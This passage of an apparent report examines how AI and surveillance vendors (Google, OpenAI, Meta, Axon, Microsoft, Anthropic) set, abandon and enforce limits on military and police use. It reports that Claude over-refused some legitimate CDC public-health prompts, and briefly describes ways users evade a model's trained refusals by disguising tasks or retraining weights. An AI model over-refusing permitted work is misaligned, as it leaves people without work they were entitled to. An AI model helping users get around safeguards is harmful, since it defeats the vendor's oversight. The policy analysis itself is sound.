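Google still had some limits on weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The withdrawal fits the distinction in the 2025 principles between custom development and general-purpose technology. Turner credits Google for withdrawing but points out that ethics reviewers can only assess what they know about. On a classified network, the Pentagon does not need to tell Google if it uses Gemini to choose targets.

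### Turner's account of the opposition inside Google

Turner's essay of 15 July 2026 is the fullest description of what staff did to stop the agreement. In late February, Turner wrote in an internal discussion channel that Google should refuse "all lawful use" terms, and more than 125 colleagues marked the message with a heart. About 250 employees then signed a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner thought one person Google could not easily replace would have more influence than a hundred ordinary engineers. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

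In March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and had lunch with Turner. Turner had drafted 25 pages of contract terms and proposed that Dean lead a body to review such contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind and had signed the same 2018 pledge, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, which Turner says they never did. Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" agreement. Google later signed one, shortly after about 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work altogether.

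Turner opposed the deal and resigned over it. The essay is most reliable on what Turner knew first-hand, such as the messages, the petition and the unanswered proposal, and less reliable on what Google's leaders did out of Turner's sight. Turner concludes that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat would have produced at least some binding terms. But Dean may have pressed Pichai hard without success.

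The campaign does seem to have affected the Pentagon. In March the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google. They remembered its withdrawal from Maven in 2018, and the brief that Google employees had signed in support of Anthropic added to their concern. If that is right, the withdrawal was still weakening trust in Google eight years later, long after the company had started taking other military work.

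Turner knew of one other person who had resigned over the agreement, and by August several employees had said publicly that they had, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean left that month to start a company, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day the company published a rewritten version that still banned customers from developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the deletion two days later. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near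 You*, hardly anyone had noticed it before then.

OpenAI recorded the update in the changelog of its *Usage Policies* (2025), where the entry for that date describes the new version as "clearer" with "more service-specific guidance". Nothing in the changelog indicated that armed forces could now be customers.

OpenAI gave two explanations for changing its policy. It first told The Intercept that it had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". It later said that some national security uses fitted its mission, and that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. OpenAI said it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such work, Army Technology reported. The second explanation is more convincing because it identifies a specific project that the old policy may not have allowed.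 It also shows that OpenAI had begun working with a military agency before it changed the rule.

The ban may have been weak even while it was in force. OpenAI declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and American military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

After OpenAI deleted three words from its usage policy, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that the company could support military operations as long as its products were not used for weapons development in a narrow sense. Later events matched her prediction. In December 2024 OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership to defend American forces against drones. In June 2025, within 18 months of the deletion, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military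 and administrative use.

### Meta's exception for American defence

Meta lifted its ban on military use of Llama for some customers and kept it for the rest. It had released Llama 2, an open-weight model, in July 2023 with a policy that prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite this policy, and named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among its partners. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that this would strengthen American security and help American open models become the world standard ahead of Chinese ones.

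Days before Meta made an exception for American defence contractors to its ban on military use of Llama, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta could not have cut them off, because they ran the model themselves. The ban therefore mainly restrained customers who cared about complying with Meta's licence, and American defence contractors were among the most likely to care. Meta announced the exception publicly, so outsiders could easily tell that the ban had ended for these customers.

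### Axon and face recognition on body cameras

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the leading supplier of police body cameras, announced on 27 June 2019 that it would not put face recognition on the cameras. Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* quoted its chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time". Smith was following Axon's AI ethics board, a panel of outside experts, which had concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body cameras. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reported that he also spoke of "serious ethical concerns".

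Pending legislation may also have influenced Axon, since a company gives up less by refusing to sell a feature that lawmakers may soon ban. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* noted that California was then considering a bill to prohibit face recognition on police body cameras, and that Massachusetts was considering a wider halt to government use.

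As a condition for ending the pause, Axon's ethics board wanted the technology to perform "with far greater accuracy" and equally well across races, ethnicities and genders, according to Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras*. But the board set no error rate and named nobody to measure it. The board had also largely broken up by the time Axon reconsidered, because nine members resigned in 2022 over a plan to put Tasers on drones.

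Axon began its return to facial recognition in December 2025, when its chief executive announced a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", that rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police still wanted it. He gave no accuracy figures, overall or by race or gender, so readers could not tell whether Axon had met the board's condition. He also disclosed that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause.

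The trial started the next day with up to 50 officers, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Their cameras scanned for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list. A former chair of Axon's ethics board told the Associated Press that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

Smith said the trial was "not a launch", which was true in the sense that Axon had promised in 2019 only that it would not commercialise the feature. But the trial ended the pause, at least in Edmonton, because officers were now wearing cameras that matched the faces of people they met against a police list, which was the use the board had advised against.

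### How long the limits lasted

The table compares these four limits with the two pauses on police face recognition from June 2020. Lengths are rounded to the nearest month, and limits or pauses still in effect are counted to early December 2026.

| Limit | Start | End | Months | Notice of the end | Stated reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | 7 June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | 80 | Blog post the same day, silent on the deleted pledges | Global competition; AI now a general-purpose technology |
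| Axon: no face matching on body cameras | 27 June 2019 | 3 December 2025 (trial in Canada) | 77 | Chief executive's post one day before | Better accuracy, clearer oversight, police demand |
| Amazon: no police use of face comparison in criminal investigations | 10 June 2020 | Still in force | 78 so far | – | – |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police | 11 June 2020 | No announced end | 78 so far | – | – |
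| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" uses | Probably February 2023 | 10 January 2024 | About 11 | Changelog entry the same day, silent on the deletion | Clarity; some national security uses fit its mission |
| Meta: no military uses of Llama | July 2023 | 4 November 2024 (US defence users) | 16 | Public announcement the same day | American security and leadership in open models |

The start date of OpenAI's ban on military use is the least certain. In February 2023, the company merged several older policies into one and added detail on prohibited uses in high-risk industries. If one of the older policies already banned military use, the ban lasted longer than 11 months.

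None of the four companies that ended a limit gave the public more than a day's notice. Employees, customers and legislators who might have objected therefore learned of each decision after the company had made it.

An average of the column of months would mean little, because two of the six limits, the Amazon and Microsoft pauses, are still in force. The four that have ended lasted 46 months on average, but that is too low an estimate for all six, since the other two have already lasted 78 months each. Averaging all six gives 57 months, but this treats the two continuing pauses as if they ended today. If nothing changed for another year, the same calculation would give 61 months.

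Statisticians call such unfinished durations censored and handle them by calculating what share of cases reached a given age, which doesn't require knowing when the ongoing ones will end. Four of the six limits here lasted more than six years, and two ended within a year and a half. Those counts will hold whatever Amazon and Microsoft do next. Both short limits covered language models, for which military demand was growing fast, but two cases are far too few to show that limits on such models are generally short.

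The list is also biased, because it contains only limits that somebody noticed. A journalist spotted OpenAI's deletion within two days because OpenAI was one of the most closely watched companies in the world. If a small maker of surveillance software promised in 2020 not to sell to the police and dropped the promise a year later, probably nobody compared the two versions of its website. Counting such cases would make the typical pause shorter than the table suggests. But companies also turn down work without announcing it, as Google did with the drone contest. Some of these refusals may have lasted for decades, and counting them could make the typical pause longer.

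### Why organisations abandon algorithms

The nearest thing to a systematic study is *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues. They studied campaigns to make organisations abandon an algorithm, meaning decide to stop designing, developing or using it because of its actual or potential harms. They chose 40 cases from research articles, three databases of AI incidents, experts and web searches. The cases covered a range of fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline, and the researchers stopped adding more when new ones no longer suggested new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms, and the rest were still in use.

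The campaigns against these systems tended to go through six phases, though not always in order. Critics discovered the system or its harms, gathered evidence and publicised it. They then argued with the algorithm's owner, who decided whether to repair or abandon it, and finally the system was wound down. Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to end them. When critics had to go to court, the process often took years.

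Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that affected the outcome or its speed: who uses the system, what its owner hopes to gain, how many other processes depend on it, whether outsiders can test it, whether the public knows about it, how visible the criticism is and how strictly the law regulates it. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. This helps to explain why police and military uses are hard to contest, since the people a drone films are not customers who can leave in protest.

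Independent tests were especially effective. Many organisations that later paused face recognition cited *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial systems. Abandoned systems could still be sold elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, the company renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

The study's figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for such campaigns, because the researchers chose well-documented cases, and cases with a dramatic ending attract more documentation. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. They did not examine how long the decisions lasted, so the study is much more informative about how refusals begin than about how they end.

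The evidence on motives is also weak, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Few owners explained publicly why they had given up an algorithm, and those who did usually cited its harms. The researchers suspected that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts had also mattered, but they could not check because they had only public documents.

### Staff, rivals, politics and money

The same problem affects any explanation of why companies reverse their refusals, but readers can check whether each explanation fits the order of events.

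Staff pressure explains well how Google's limit began, but it explains less about how it ended. The letter, the resignations, the decision not to renew Maven and the principles all came within about ten weeks. By May 2026 the letter against the new agreement had about a thousand signatures, compared with more than 3,000 in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff throughout the industry, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. These changes may explain why Google could ignore the protest, but they don't explain why it wanted military work.

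Rivals' conduct fits the sequence better. OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, Meta made its exception that November, and Google deleted its pledge three months later. In April 2026 Google accepted terms for classified work similar to those OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. Each company that loosened its policy made it harder for the next to argue that its refusal kept AI out of the military, and easier to say that it was only following the industry. However, Google made its pledge in 2018 even though Amazon and Microsoft had made none, so willing competitors do not always prevent a refusal. Competition may matter more now because the Pentagon can choose among several comparable models.

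Many observers suspected that politics influenced Google's decision. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came only weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but the new administration cannot have started the trend, because OpenAI changed its policy a year before Trump returned to office and Meta announced its exception the day before the election.

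Politics is a much stronger explanation for the terms Google accepted in 2026. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of 9 January gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" clauses. By the time Google signed, Anthropic had refused such a clause, and the Pentagon had then declared it a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from military work. Google could see that it might also be excluded if it refused.

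Revenue gives companies a lasting reason to reverse, but the same amount of money matters more to some than to others. Palazzolo saw OpenAI's change as a way into a "lucrative" defence market, and a $200 million contract was significant for a company with about $4 billion in revenue in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $350 billion that year, so a contract of that size would have added less than a tenth of one percent. The government's much larger spending on cloud computing mattered more to Google, as did the risk that officials would come to see it as unreliable. The commercial motive is clearest at Axon, because the police are its main customers and Smith himself listed their demand among the reasons to resume.

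Money and competition probably explain most of the changes companies made in 2024 and early 2025, while direct government pressure best explains how much Google conceded in 2026. Google had already removed the pledge, so its negotiators had no published rule to cite when the Pentagon asked it to allow every lawful use.

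## How a vendor can enforce a refusal

A company can keep a refusal in place for years and still fail to enforce it if the customer ignores the rule and the company doesn't notice or can't respond. Vendors have six main ways to enforce a refusal, ranked here roughly from weakest to strongest: a public statement, a contractual limit, an identity check at sale, monitoring of use, refusals built into the model, and switching off the service. The ranking is approximate because even a vendor that can switch off a service in seconds needs a way to find out when it should.

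### Public statements and contracts

A company that breaks a public promise loses some of its reputation, but only if someone finds out. Outsiders can rarely inspect a vendor's sales, so a vendor can avoid this penalty by keeping a sale secret.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI companies keep such promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Starting in July 2023, leading companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a copy). The researchers used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting weights, averaging 17 percent,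 with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

These scores are much better evidence that outsiders can't check voluntary promises than that companies broke about half of them. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company that did nothing, and there are good reasons to keep security measures private. The scores could also be too high, if a company described a practice it did not follow. None of the eight commitments was a promise to turn away a class of customers, which costs a company sales.

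A contractual limit is stronger than a promise because the vendor can end the contract or sue if the customer breaks it. But the vendor has to discover the breach first. A customer has little reason to report itself, and if it uses the AI on a classified network, anyone who tells the vendor may be committing a crime.

### Identity checks and monitoring

A vendor can enforce a simple moratorium by checking who the buyer is, and sometimes who owns the buyer, at the time of sale, since it only has to turn away everyone in the excluded class. Excluded buyers can get around this check by using resellers or affiliates.

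To enforce a usage restriction, a vendor has to know what its approved customers are doing, and an identity check can't show that. An identity check isn't enough to enforce Amazon's moratorium either, because the moratorium lets police departments search for missing persons.

A vendor can monitor a customer's use through metadata or content. Metadata includes which account is active, which services it uses, and how much data it stores and where. Content is the data itself, such as files or prompts. Metadata can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not whether the files are intercepted phone calls or training videos.

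Customers can hide stored content from a vendor by encrypting it before they upload it and keeping the key. This works less well for prompts. A language model normally has to process them in readable form, so whoever runs the servers can usually inspect them. If the customer runs the servers, the vendor may see neither content nor metadata.

### Built-in refusals and switching off

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A trained refusal works without the developer seeing the request, even if the model runs on a classified network.

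A model's refusals depend only on the text it receives, so a user may get around them by describing a real strike as an exercise or dividing the task into harmless-looking pieces. A customer with a copy of the parameters can also retrain the model to stop refusing. For these reasons, developers often add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A classifier is easier to update than the model, but it protects only systems where somebody keeps it running.

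Built-in refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A public health agency may need to ask about dangerous diseases in ways that would look suspicious from a stranger, so governments can have innocent reasons for wanting a model that refuses less.

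Switching off the service is the strongest measure because the customer can't ignore it. It works only if the vendor controls the servers or accounts and knows which ones to disable. The vendor can't switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own machines, and a customer with several accounts may move its work to another one.

### Microsoft's first review in Israel

Microsoft has used this power against the Israeli military. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*). The military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile intelligence from mass surveillance, including transcribed and translated phone calls and text messages. It then checked this intelligence against its own AI systems for targeting air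 strikes.

After employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defence had broken its terms of service.

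Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied. The review covered neither, so its finding of "no evidence" applied to only part of the ministry's computing. Even for that part, the finding did not establish that no harm had occurred.

### The stored phone calls

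On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The partners' version, published in +972 Magazine as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

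The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of recorded calls. The reporters could not determine how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them the unit's archive had helped officers plan lethal air strikes in Gaza.

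Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. But an intelligence source said executives at its Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of server space and that the files were audio.

Both accounts could be true if local staff knew more than headquarters. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that senior people at Microsoft worried that some Israeli employees had not been fully open about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. Some staff also held Israeli security clearances, which may have limited what they could lawfully tell their employer.

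### The second review and the cut-off

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation.

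These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's finding contradicts the Israeli army's claim, made after the report appeared, that the company had never helped it store or process data. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

Microsoft could use its business records to confirm the Guardian's report, but it probably couldn't have uncovered the surveillance from them without the report. The first review also used internal documents and found no breach. By August, journalists had told Microsoft which unit to examine, what it was storing and where. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information Microsoft could not get without breaching its privacy commitments.

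Microsoft could discover more by reading the files of customers it suspects, but doing so would alarm hospitals, banks and other customers with sensitive data. Microsoft's privacy rule is therefore reasonable, but it means the company must rely on leaks to enforce its ban on mass surveillance.

### What stayed in service

Smith did not name the unit that had lost access. Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms, according to sources cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

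The ministry kept most of its Microsoft services. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft wrote that it still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. It also continued to help protect Israel against cyberattacks. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had campaigned against the contracts, called the cut-off a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it covered only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

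The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not answer when the Associated Press asked how it would stop the military from moving its surveillance work to one of them. Microsoft could look for a sudden rise in storage on another subscription, but the military could make the rise harder to notice by spreading the files across many subscriptions.

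An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article, claimed that the cut-off had already affected signals intelligence. Neither gave details. The official had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the article's author wanted Israel to build its own cloud capacity, which is easier to justify if the damage was serious.

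The official's claim is somewhat more plausible because the unit had seven weeks to prepare between the Guardian's report and the cut-off. In that time the military hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. If Unit 8200 had already copied its recordings elsewhere, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without destroying the archive.

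An earlier cut-off might have been more effective, but Microsoft would have had to act on a newspaper report before checking it. It could perhaps have frozen the accounts during the review, but that would have been a drastic step against a military customer at war. If the allegation had proved false, other governments would have had good reason to distrust the company.

Microsoft's action has probably made some governments more wary anyway. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that companies as well as governments may now use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. The Israel Democracy Institute article urged Israel to develop its own systems or demand "ironclad contractual guarantees". If customers obtain such guarantees, a vendor may still be technically able to switch off a service but no longer have the legal right to do so.

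### What has happened since

Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. It said it would strengthen its review of national security contracts before signing them, re-examine how it manages employees' foreign security clearances, and review its policies when circumstances change. It also promised staff more guidance and described a new channel for them to report misuse anonymously.

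These measures address a weakness, since employees may know things that don't appear in billing records. But Microsoft did not publish how many contracts it had refused or how many accounts it had examined, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the changes work. Davies and Abraham noted that the report did not mention staff departures, although Microsoft had said a month earlier that the head of its Israeli business would leave.

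The services Microsoft kept providing are still causing disputes. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups alleged that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle the app's security and authentication, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Amnesty International's Security Lab had independently reviewed the whistleblower records behind the claim.

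On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its Israeli contracts, as announced in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The campaigners object to business that the 2025 decision left in place, so neither action is evidence that Microsoft restored the services it had disabled.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic had far less control over Claude Gov, its model for national security customers, than Microsoft had over Azure. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in detail in its 27 August 2026 ruling for Anthropic.

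The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and sets a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. A deployed model does not change by itself, and to update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before the Pentagon uses it. Anthropic could withhold the next model, but this would not disable the one already in use.

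Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed even offensive cyber operations but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Claude Gov might still refuse some requests because of its training, but the court did not identify any trained refusal aimed at the two prohibited uses.

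Most of these facts came from sworn statements by Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it couldn't disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The Pentagon had called the company a supply-chain risk partly because it might do so. But the government had just as strong an interest in proving that Anthropic had such access, and it offered no contrary evidence and eventually retreated from the claim. The court's description is therefore probably reliable.

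Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it had to learn about military uses from other people. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, said that one of its executives had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

When Bloomberg News asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

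Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. He presented this as a demand for a role in military decisions. But even then, Anthropic would have known about a forbidden use only if the Pentagon had chosen to call.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says it kept much more control when it agreed on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company prohibits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

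OpenAI runs the models it supplies to the Pentagon only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It also operates and updates the classifiers that screen how the models are used, and says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the limits on their use. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

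The table compares this arrangement with the two earlier ones.

| Arrangement | What the vendor can see | Whether it can block a request | Whether it can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure services for Israel's defence ministry | Business records such as storage use; it does not open customers' files in such investigations | Not disclosed | Yes; it disabled some subscriptions in 2025 |
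| Anthropic's Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Neither prompts nor risk scores | No | Not for a model already deployed |
| OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified cloud, as OpenAI describes them | Enough to verify its limits | Probably, through its own safeguards | It may terminate the contract after a breach |

OpenAI argued that other laboratories had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own approach was safer. The court's later findings on Claude Gov support that comparison. Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

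Outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers through a lawsuit. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out all of it. The papers on Google and xAI contained no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

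Even perfect classifiers would enforce only the limits in the contract, which are looser than they appear in OpenAI's summary. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI says later changes in law or policy can't weaken its protections, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published text supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable DoD directives" without a date.

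On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance, under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying their personal data. The rule on buying data closes an important gap, since agencies can often buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. But a classifier can flag a search of Americans' data without showing whether the surveillance was intentional, so OpenAI would probably need its cleared staff to investigate.

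OpenAI also argues that cloud-only deployment makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but less so for one with a reliable data link, since software on a distant server could choose a target and send the drone its instructions.

The Pentagon's acceptance of these safeguards is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI, however, says it can update the classifiers around its models while the Pentagon is using them. A vendor needs some power to interrupt use if it is to enforce limits, and the Pentagon seems to have tolerated OpenAI having that power.

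### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that would seldom refuse its requests. The request appeared in a contract document, P00003, which listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models" and defined them as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February, though that version may not have contained the disputed phrase.

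A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Within days the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

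The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The Intercept disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the government's reversals does not depend on OpenAI's word. The signed text would largely settle the question, but neither side had provided it when The Intercept published.

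Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but the phrase could also describe a model that stops refusing ordinary military questions while separate classifiers still block prohibited uses. OpenAI wrote in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training. If a model rarely refused, the classifiers and cleared staff would matter much more, because they would have to catch the requests it no longer declined. The released copy of the 27 February agreement has a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

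## How refused customers still obtain the product

Leakage occurs when a refused customer gets the vendor's product another way, even if the vendor enforces the refusal in its direct dealings with that customer. It differs from substitution, in which the customer gets a similar product from another supplier. A vendor can try to stop leakage because it has some control over its own distributors, licences and accounts, but it has no control over what its rivals sell.

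### Four routes

A refused customer can buy the product through a reseller, and the vendor may never learn who the final buyer is. A partner can also build the product into its own software, as Palantir did when it supplied Claude to US agencies. Or the refused customer's foreign subsidiary or other affiliate can buy the product and share it. A vendor that checks only the buyer's address will miss this, which is an argument for rules based on ownership, like Anthropic's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control.

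The customer may also keep using units or licences it bought before the refusal. Charles Forrest's disputed claim about British police and Rekognition partly concerns this route. With hosted AI models, a refused customer can also vary any of the four routes by opening an account under a false identity.

The two best-documented examples come from Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, and Cellebrite, which makes tools for unlocking phones. Neither example is a refusal to sell AI, but both companies sold through resellers, and their equipment worked without the maker's help. Many AI models also reach customers through intermediaries, and some run on machines the developer does not control.

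### Polaroid in South Africa

Under apartheid, every black South African had to carry a passbook, which the government used to control where people lived and travelled. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at Polaroid, came across a mock-up of a passbook in a company laboratory, according to Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013). She and a colleague, Ken Williams, founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. The group demanded that Polaroid stop all sales to South Africa until apartheid ended, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*.

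Polaroid's assistant secretary wrote in a memo that there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government was using ID-2, the company's identity-photograph system, to implement apartheid. The memo, quoted in Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, added that Polaroid had sold every ID-2 in the country to an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch. The company later acknowledged, in October, that the distributor had sold other Polaroid equipment to the government, according to *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (1970). The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* reported that, by Polaroid's own figures, its equipment took 20 percent of all passbook photographs in 1970.

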